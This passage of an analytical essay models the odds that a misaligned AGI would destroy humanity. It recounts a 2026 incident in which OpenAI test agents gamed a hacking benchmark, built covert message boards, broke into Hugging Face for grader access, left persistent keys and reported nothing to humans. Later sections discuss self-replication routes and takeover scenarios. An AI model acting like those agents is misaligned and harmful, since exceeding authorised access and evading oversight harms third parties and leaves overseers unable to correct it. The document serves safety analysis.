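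Automation removes this protection, and the last few jobs matter most. Suppose that making chips takes 1,000 different inputs, and robots can supply 990 of them. The people who supply the other ten could still halt production. But if the AGI had stockpiled five years' worth of those ten, it might have time to automate those jobs too before the stockpile ran out. The AGI might not need to speed up automation itself, because companies would already be buying robots to save money.

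### The attack on Hugging Face

RAND's other requirements concern an AI's goals and what it can do without being stopped. The best evidence on both comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking somebody without authorisation. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

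OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure everything they could do.

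Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them found that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

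The agents worked out almost at once how the test generated its flags, which gave them a way to cheat. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and they concluded that a grader would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI had never built one, so they could have just submitted the flags.

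Some of the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might have information about the grader. On 10 July, an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face on the public internet, and the next day it found a way to make the company's servers return private data. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

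### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as joining for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or other agents' records, 66 for passwords or infrastructure of general use, and 21 to help the other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail.

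Nobody had given the agents the goal of controlling Hugging Face's servers. They sought access because it might help with their assigned task, as instrumental convergence predicts. The attack therefore supports premise 1 of the argument for quick destruction, but the support is limited because the agents sought the kind of access that might get them a passing grade, and the records contain no sign of a plan to rule anything.

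The agents also did less to preserve themselves than the theory might suggest. Some agreed to crash their own programs or end their runs early so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. One group asked for volunteers willing to accept "permadeath". The theory explains part of this, because an agent that thinks it has already failed loses little by ending its run. But some agents gave up plenty of remaining time after others urged them to think of the hundreds who would benefit. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may explain why they put the group first. Either way, people shouldn't count on each AI looking after only itself.

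Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this manipulation. Most carried on, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

None of the 1,200 agents told a human about the attack, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it was about 1 in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Both are plausible, since about 95% of the agents were copies of one model and all of them were reading the same messages. This makes it less likely that some friendly AIs in a large population would protect us from the rest.

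The agents duplicated each other's work, overwrote shared files and mistook each other's test signals for real ones. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. But they also invented mailboxes, assigned work, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. They did all this in less than a week, without being told to organise.

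This whole account calls for some caution. The investigators had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself carried out about 5% of the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed that the model tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which would be the most useful thing to know.

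### How people responded

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and on 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June an alert led security staff to agents probing the internal network, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the package store, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff took the store offline, closed the security holes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July. The next day agents were leaving messages again by a different method.

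Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. It found no evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, after another alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including passwords for a security monitoring tool.

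OpenAI then responded quickly. It stopped the test and blocked it from running again, cut off the agents' internet access, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, although it found one more version still running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it.

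This pause shows that a company will give up a model when the harm is public and the model is expendable. OpenAI had built the model for research, had no plans to release it, and let only a few of its staff use it. Switching off an AGI that ran hospitals and brought in most of a company's income would be a much harder decision. The attack had also largely faded before anyone intervened. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why.

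Other companies have had similar trouble. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing, and Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't swarm and escape from tests, and researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

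The fact that everybody survived July 2026 hardly helps us tell whether a future AGI would be deadly, because we should expect to have survived either way. The agents never tried to kill anyone, and they had no control over anything that could have done it. A capable AGI attempting a takeover would also have reason to stay quiet until it was ready, whereas these agents made so much noise that they crashed a server.

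The incident is better evidence about human defences. The company had strong reasons to watch its agents closely, but it misread earlier alerts and took nine days to connect the agents to an attack that had been in the news.

### Copies that outlast a shutdown

OpenAI could end the incident because the agents were running on its own computers. An AI that copied itself elsewhere would be harder to remove. METR described this possibility in 2024, before it investigated the attack. In its scenario, rogue AIs earn money, perhaps through online fraud, and spend it on computers that run more copies. The copies are spread over many hidden locations, so shutting down one location leaves the others running. METR found no decisive obstacle to the AIs reaching large numbers, but didn't predict that they would.

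The UK's AI Security Institute has separately tested the skills a model would need to replicate itself: getting resources, copying out the file that contains the model, setting it up on new computers, and staying there. In results from early 2025, the best of five models had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The Institute concluded that they weren't yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. Those models are now old, and the agents of July 2026 were clearly much better at breaking into computers.

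The July attack also showed a simpler way to persist. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. They could have done this even if the earlier agents were no longer running. Anyone cleaning up after a rogue AI would therefore have to find what it left behind as well as every copy of it.

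Whether rogue copies spread or die out depends on whether they are copied faster than they are removed. Suppose 100 copies double every month. If defenders then delete 40% of them each month, there will be about 890 after a year, but if they delete 60%, there will be about seven. A modest improvement in detection can therefore turn growth into decline. Defenders also have an advantage over people fighting ordinary computer viruses, because the most capable AIs need specialised chips and couldn't run on most people's laptops.

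A population of such AIs that neither grew much nor died out would be a stable version of the contested period. It might last for years, as spam has, without killing anyone. The danger is that the copies would still be there when robots became good enough to replace people, or when one of the copies found a way to improve itself.

### How fast the balance could shift

How quickly an AGI grows stronger matters for more than the date of a takeover, because an abrupt shift in power can ruin bargains that a gradual one would allow. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AIs can do, $C_{\text{AI}}$, and people's ability to understand, watch and stop them, $C_{\text{control}}$:

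$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

The gap widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second, though they warn that this isn't necessarily dangerous, since people may have safety to spare. Nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, but the gap is still a useful way to look at July 2026. The agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, while Hugging Face took about two days to lock them out and OpenAI took nine days to understand what had happened. Attackers that much faster than the defenders can win without superhuman intelligence.

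The greatest uncertainty is about AIs that do AI research. Better AIs could make research faster, which would produce even better AIs. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and every doubling makes research twice as fast. Let $h$ be how many times more work each doubling needs than the one before. The $n$th doubling then takes $(h/2)^{n-1}$ years, and small differences in $h$ lead to very different futures:

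| Growth in difficulty, $h$ | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.8 years | 27 days |
| 2 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 2.5 | 33 years | 7.5 years |

In the top row, after three years of AI progress, the next few months would bring more change than the first two years combined. In the bottom row, progress would slow down even though AIs do the research and the machines and feedback are the same as in the top row.

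We cannot infer $h$ from how much research AIs already do, because a company's AIs might write nearly all its code while each new discovery took more effort than the last. Past progress gives some evidence about $h$, but most of that evidence comes from years when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing quickly.

Work that AIs can't speed up would limit the pace too. If a tenth of the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast. An AI might get round this by designing better experiments or learning more from each one, but building a chip factory would still take physical work. Such work therefore slows an AGI both while it improves itself and while it builds what it needs to survive without people. Even after a very fast rise in intelligence, an AGI could depend on power workers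 for years and have to keep them alive.

### Conquests and vanished species

History has many examples of a stronger party meeting a weaker one, though none involves AI. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca empire with fewer than 200 men. He had horses and steel, and the Incas had just been through a civil war. But the last independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, so even this famously sudden conquest was contested for forty years. The people of the Andes suffered terribly, and disease killed a large part of them, yet millions of their descendants are alive today.

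The Spanish conquest of the Incas shows that a tiny group can take control of a large society quickly, especially if that society is divided. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterward. The Spanish wanted miners and farmers, they needed the same air and food as the people they conquered, and some of them argued on religious grounds that those people had rights. An AGI with good robots wouldn't need human labor, and only its own goals would restrain it. On the other hand, humans would be building the AGI and may be able to inspect it beforehand or switch it off, which the Incas couldn't do with the Spanish.

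Other species have often done worse than conquered peoples. The first humans reached New Zealand about 700 years ago and found moa, flightless birds that could grow taller than a person. All nine species were gone within about two centuries. The settlers hunted moa for food and didn't hate them or plan to exterminate them. Rats, meanwhile, have thrived around humans despite centuries of efforts to get rid of them.

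Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to turn comparisons of this kind into numbers. He gathered several *reference classes*, groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble, and worked out how often those events had ended in extinction or in a transfer of resources. These are some of his weighted averages for effects over fifty years:

| What AGI is compared to | Chance of extinction | Share of resources taken |
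|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 31% |

He estimated the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16–26%. Judging by history, AGI is much more likely to take over a large part of the world than to kill everyone in it. He considers this difference the distinctive result of the exercise.

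The figures are fragile, as he admits, and depend heavily on the kind of average used. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, but their geometric mean, which gives small numbers more influence, is 1%. Switching to the geometric mean in the comparison with species lowers the estimated chance of extinction from 6.7% to 0.5%.

The estimated chance that an invention wipes out humanity depends on which past inventions count as threatening. None has done so yet, but Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that still allows for the possibility. After $n$ inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes it is $0.5/(n+1)$. That chance is 0.6% if we count the 81 inventions in the list, but 6% if we decide that only seven of them were really threatening.

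Each comparison also has limits. Asteroids don't make plans or adapt when people defend themselves, so comparing AGI to them probably understates the danger. We also couldn't have observed a past in which an asteroid had already wiped us out. Animals lost to humans partly for biological reasons, such as breeding too slowly to replace those that hunters killed, and they couldn't negotiate. A government is stronger than any of its citizens, but it consists of people, who would die too if it killed everyone.

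The estimates also cover every kind of superhuman AGI, including aligned ones, whereas the argument for quick destruction assumes a misaligned one. If half of all AGIs were misaligned and only those could cause extinction, an overall chance of 4% would mean 8% for the misaligned ones, which is still far from near-certainty. Anyone who expects a misaligned AGI to kill everyone needs reasons to think it would differ from everything in the table. The best reason is probably that it could do without people altogether.

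### The silent sky

Humans may not be the first to face this problem. The galaxy has billions of planets, many much older than the Earth, yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked where everybody was. One possible explanation is that civilisations tend to build AGI, which then destroys them.

That answer overlooks the AGI itself, which would still exist after killing its makers. If it wanted energy, it would have the same reasons as a living civilisation to spread and surround stars with solar collectors. The theory that AGIs usually kill their makers and the theory that they usually serve them therefore both predict a sky full of enormous machinery. The absence of such machinery counts about equally against both, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

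We might also be unable to see such machines until just before they arrived. Suppose an AGI set out from a galaxy 100 million light years away at 99% of the speed of light. The light from its departure would reach us after 100 million years, and the AGI itself only about a million years later. If it had arrived earlier in Earth's history, it might have used up the planet before humans evolved. Anyone who can ask why we see no such machines must live somewhere that none has yet consumed.

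The silence of the sky fits a disaster in which the machines die too. An AI that destroyed its makers before it could run its own power stations would leave a quiet planet. But life may simply be very rare, which would explain the silence without any AI disaster.

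## What instability implies for the odds of survival

An AGI might need years of preparation to kill everyone. During that time, the contest could end differently if people switched the AGI off, or if it took control and left them alive. The odds of survival therefore depend on how quickly extinction would come compared with these other endings, and a small model can make this relationship exact.

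### Fast endings and bad endings

Suppose a misaligned AGI exists and each exit from the contested period has a constant yearly hazard rate: $e$ for extinction, $d$ for lasting disempowerment and $s$ for a safe order. The chance that the contest is still going after $t$ years is $\exp(-(e+d+s)t)$. Adding up the chance of extinction at every moment gives

$$P(\text{extinction})=\int_0^\infty e\,\exp(-(e+d+s)t)\,dt=\frac{e}{e+d+s},$$

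and the contest lasts $1/(e+d+s)$ years on average. A hazard rate isn't quite a yearly probability. A rate of 0.10 acting alone gives a 9.5% chance of an ending within a year, and a rate of 1 gives 63%. Rates can exceed 1 if the average wait is shorter than a year.

The rates in this table are only illustrations:

| Case | $e$ | $d$ | $s$ | Average length | Extinction | Disempowerment | Safe order |
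|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 years | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Everything ten times faster | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Extinction twice as fast | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.3 years | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Shutdown much easier | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1 year | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Deadlock | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100 years | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Making everything ten times faster shortens the contest without changing the odds of survival. Making shutdown easier also shortens it, but cuts the chance of extinction to 10%. Everyone eventually dies in the deadlock, which is by far the most stable case.

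So the instability of a world with a non-Friendly AGI doesn't by itself show whether people would survive. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely has to believe that $e$ is 19 times as large as $d + s$. Evidence that the contest would be fast supports this belief only if speed makes the other exits less likely relative to extinction, as it might if an AGI improved itself in a week and left people no time to shut it down.

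Speed does affect forecasts with a deadline. In the starting case, the chance of extinction within ten years is 43%. If all three rates were a tenth as large, it would be 9%, although the chance that the contest eventually ends in extinction would still be 50%. Two forecasters could therefore give very different odds of extinction in the next decade while agreeing on the odds that it eventually happens.

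### Three centuries of disempowerment

The model treats disempowerment as an ending, but powerless people can still die out. Suppose they face a small constant risk of extinction each year under the AGI's rule. In the starting case, a quarter of contests end in disempowerment, so 300 years of it would change the total like this:

| Yearly risk under disempowerment | Chance that disempowered people die out within 300 years | Total chance of extinction |
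|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 56% |
| 1% | 95% | 74% |

The middle row is close to Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover, if we spread that risk evenly over the period. But more of the danger would probably come from an AGI's early expansion than from its later rule.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish avoiding extinction for a limited period from avoiding it for good, and constant risks show why this matters. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the chance that humanity survives to time $t$ as

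$$M(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t m(u)\,du\right),$$

where $m(u)$ is the hazard of extinction at time $u$. If $m$ stays constant, extinction is certain eventually, however small $m$ is, and humanity's expected remaining lifespan is $1/m$. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives people 1,000 years on average. They have a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard falls fast enough. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, that chance would be about 82%.

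The hazard might also rise. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that runs the economy without noticing that growth is slowly making the planet more dangerous, perhaps through pollution or through weapons that somebody could set off. In one version, the hazard increases steadily with time, and the expected lifespan is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}},$$

where $g$ is the economy's growth rate and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly growth adds to the danger. With 30% growth and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the yearly hazard starts at zero and rises by only 0.03 percentage points a year, but people last just 72 years on average. The AI in this example might even have started out with good intentions. A safe order that can't correct its mistakes could therefore end in extinction too.

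### When extra time helps

If people found a way to slow everything down tenfold, the starting case would last 50 years instead of five. People alive at the time would gain decades of life, which is worth a great deal, but the odds of extinction would still be 50%.

Extra time improves the odds only if it changes the ratio between the rates. Suppose people manage to contain the AGI completely for five years, so that nothing can end the contest, and then the containment fails. What happens next depends on what people and machines did during those five years:

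| Change during the five years | Chance of extinction afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Safety research doubles $s$ | 40% |
| Better robots double $e$ | 67% |
| Both | 57% |

In the last row, people used the time well, but extinction still became more likely. Safety research doubled $s$, but better robots doubled $e$, while $d$ stayed the same. Extinction and a safe order therefore both became more likely and disempowerment less likely, with the chance of a safe order rising from 25% to 29%. Without the better robots, the same research would have cut the chance of extinction to 40%. This is a reason to restrict the things that would let an AGI survive without people, such as fully automated chip factories, while safety research continues. A delay that froze both kinds of work would give people more time but leave the odds unchanged.

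### What survival would teach us

Suppose a misaligned AGI has existed for three years and everyone is still alive. This should change our estimate of how dangerous it is, and we can calculate by how much.

Take two theories. According to one, the yearly hazard of extinction is 1, and according to the other it is 0.01. Leave out the other exits for the moment, and suppose we considered both theories equally likely at the start. The first gives humanity a 5% chance of lasting three years and the second gives it 97%, so Bayes' rule gives

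$$P(\text{hazard of 1}\mid\text{three years})=\frac{\exp(-3)}{\exp(-3)+\exp(-0.03)}\approx 0.05.$$

The more dangerous theory would still have a 27% chance of being right after one year, but less than a 1% chance after five.

Three quiet years are strong evidence against very fast destruction, but they barely help us choose between a hazard of 0.01 and one of 0.001, since humanity would very probably survive three years under either. They are also only weak evidence against the theory that the AGI is waiting until robots can replace people. Suppose we give equal starting odds to three theories: very fast destruction, a constant hazard of 0.01, and waiting, where the hazard is zero for ten years and then jumps to 1. After three quiet years, the waiting theory has about a 49% chance of being right, slightly more than the constant-hazard theory.

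Once we include the other ways the contest could end, three years without a resolution is evidence against every theory that predicted a quick one. It counts equally against the prediction that humans would shut the AGI down within months and the prediction that it would kill everyone within months. The evidence bears on how likely the contest is to end in a given period, but not on the relative likelihood of each ending. People who had lived beside a misaligned AGI for years could reasonably conclude that the arrangement was more stable than they had feared, without becoming more confident that it would end well.

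### The objection that only survivors can observe

A well-known objection to learning from survival in this way is that if everyone had died, nobody would be around to notice. Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, whichever theory is true, so the result seems to be no evidence.

The usual reply is a story made famous by the philosopher John Leslie. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but his survival still needs an explanation, which is probably that the marksmen meant to miss. He was much more likely to be alive to observe anything if they wanted to spare him. Similarly, people's chance of being alive to observe anything after three years is 97% on one theory and 5% on the other.

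An astronaut on a self-sufficient Mars base who listens to Earth's radio broadcasts would survive either way. She would hear silence if everyone on Earth had died, so the objection doesn't apply to her, and after three years of broadcasts she should give the dangerous theory a 5% chance. It would be strange for a friend on Earth with the same information to insist that the chance was still 50%.

The objection is harder to answer if the universe contains many planets like ours. Suppose a million of them build an AGI. After three years, about 50,000 still have people on them if the hazard is 1, and about 970,000 if it is 0.01. Either way there are survivors, and they all see the same thing. If you treat yourself as a random member of whatever group of survivors exists, you learn nothing and stay at 50%. If you instead give more weight to theories that put more people in your position, you return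 to 5%. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and each has odd consequences elsewhere.

The case for updating on survival seems stronger for an AGI, if the people updating were alive when it appeared. They could have worked out beforehand what they would believe if they were still alive in three years, and surviving gives them no reason to change that conclusion. The objection to updating is much more convincing for the asteroids of a billion years ago, because nobody existed to reason beforehand and humans could evolve only on a planet that had escaped the worst of them.

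Even someone who fully accepts the observer-selection objection can learn from events that leave witnesses, such as disempowerment, failed attacks, and disasters that kill millions but not everyone. If a theory predicts ten failed attempts to exterminate humanity for each successful one, several years without any attempt is evidence against it, and observer selection does not weaken that evidence.

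### When the clock starts

Surviving the years before such an AGI exists is no evidence that we would survive the years after, just as twenty years of summer driving don't show someone how likely they are to crash on ice. Humanity has survived the wide use of chatbots since 2022, but that doesn't show it would survive a misaligned AGI. The time since AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't count either, because those agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

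It may be hard to tell when a dangerous AGI has come into existence. Growiec and Prettner mention writers who argue that AGI is already here, and a misaligned AGI might pretend to be friendly. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a dangerous AGI has existed for the past three years and an 80% chance that none exists yet. Our survival then lowers the probability of the theory with a hazard of 1 from 50% to only 45%, whereas it would fall to 5% if we were sure the AGI had existed for those three years. Survival is much less reassuring in this case because there may have been no dangerous AGI to survive.

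### Four ways to survive

The hazard model needs rates that nobody knows how to measure. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take a different approach and ask what would have to go right. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
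- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable AIs that have the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four survival stories fail. The three philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where a single head saves everyone. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first coin lands tails, multiplied by the chance that the second lands tails given that the first did, and so on. They see a serious difficulty for each story. Companies are putting a lot of talent and money into making AI more powerful. A ban would have to hold worldwide even though everyone has an interest in getting ahead. AIs are likely to want scarce resources and to resist our attempts to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as AIs become more powerful, which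 may not be possible.

They then calculate the chance of destruction for several imaginary people. The last two columns below extend their arithmetic to cases where some of the coins have already landed tails:

| Person | Chance of each story, in the order above | Chance of destruction | If both plateaus have failed | If alignment has failed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
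| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% | 50% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 30% | 60% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 72% | 90% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 81% | 90% |

Modest differences in the odds given to each survival story compound into large differences in the chance of destruction. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each story. For someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, Cappelen and colleagues report a range of 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%. They think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau must put the chance that alignment or oversight succeeds above 75% to get a risk below 5%.

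The argument for quick destruction assumes a misaligned AGI strong enough to contest control, so both plateaus have failed. It is less clear whether alignment has failed too, because an AGI that took over but kept people alive out of slight concern would be misaligned in the usual sense, yet its goals would have prevented destruction. For a non-Friendly AGI in general, the answer therefore lies between the last two columns. The moderate optimist would then raise their estimate of the danger from 6.25% to between 25% and 50%.

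Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. But they count as survival a world where AIs hold political power and leave people free in their private lives. Their figures therefore cover more than extinction but not every kind of disempowerment.

The long horizon also makes oversight look harder than it would over a few decades. If oversight had a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. To reach the moderate optimist's 50%, the chance of failure would have to stay at about one in 4,300 a year for longer than any government has lasted.

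### How the choice of steps affects the answer

Growiec and Prettner divide the future differently. Let $p_1$ be the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over, and $p_3$ the chance that it is misaligned when it does. An AI that starts out aligned may still go wrong later and be unable to correct itself, with chance $p_4$. The chance of doom, which for them includes permanent disempowerment, is

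$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2\left[p_3+(1-p_3)p_4\right].$$

If all four chances are 50%, the result is about 19%. Answering 50% to all of Cappelen and colleagues' questions gave 6.25%. If people answer 50% because they have no idea, the figure they get therefore depends mainly on how somebody else divided up the problem. That is a good reason to distrust such figures, though the models are still useful for making people say where they disagree.

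Two similar estimates of the chance of doom can also imply very different odds of surviving a takeover. If AI is certain to arrive, 80% likely to take over and only 10% likely to fail at each of the last two steps, the chance of doom is 15%. That is close to the 19% above, which assumes a 50% chance at every step. But once AI has taken over, the chance of doom is 19% under the first set of assumptions and 75% under the second. Growiec and Prettner count every misaligned takeover as doom, so we can't use their formula to judge whether a misaligned AI would spare people.

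### What experts estimate

AI Impacts has run some of the largest surveys of AI researchers. For the round of late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. They tried three wordings, each on a different group, and all three joined human extinction to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

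| What causes the disaster | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row can't be right if the first one is, because every disaster caused by losing control of advanced AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances, and so can't be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimate by bringing a vivid story to mind. Another question asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, which should make disaster more likely, if anything. But when they divided 100% between outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction an average of only 9%.

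Grace and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They note that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, the median for the first wording had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Many people choose round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three wordings, about half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those at the leading AI companies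 were probably underrepresented.

These answers also predate all the incidents of 2026. In December 2024, 34% of respondents wanted slower AI progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions and samples differ, so we can't measure the change, but researchers may well have become more worried.

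In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters about a disaster in which AI directly kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. The same experts should give extinction a lower probability, since it requires far more deaths, unless they expect it to happen too gradually to count as such a disaster. The gap between the two estimates also shows how much a forecast can depend on the conditions it assumes.

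Estimates of extinction alone are harder to find. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points. But forecasters on such a site have nothing to gain by predicting extinction correctly, since nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

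Several well-known researchers have given much higher figures for the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts it at over 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

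Williams's figure is unusual because we could test it fairly soon. Suppose we considered his 70% and a constant risk of 10% per decade equally likely to be right. If three years passed without regulation or a slowdown, and people survived, his figure would have about a 24% chance of being right. If governments did step in, survival would not be evidence for or against it.

The answers depend on who is asked as much as on how they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% in answer to nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. People who choose to attend an event on AI existential risk are presumably not typical. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 language models, and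 their answers were close together, with 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published surveys, in which case their answers add no new evidence.

These estimates use different outcomes, conditions and deadlines:

| Estimate | Outcome | Condition | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' latest survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 10% |
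| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Rapid AI progress | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Metaculus | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | None | 2100 | About 3% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | None | A decade | Over 10% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction | Misaligned AIs have taken over | 300 years | 25% |

None of the surveys asks how likely extinction would be if a misaligned AGI already existed, and we can't work it out from their answers. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, with 4 of those 10 percentage points for extinction caused by a misaligned AGI and none for extinction from other causes. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that such an AGI will ever exist, she must think it would have a 20% chance of causing extinction. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will exist, she must think it would have an 80%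 chance of causing extinction. A low answer to the survey is therefore compatible with near-certainty that a misaligned AGI would kill everyone, while a high answer might come from someone who mostly fears that people will survive without power.

### Why the date of extinction matters

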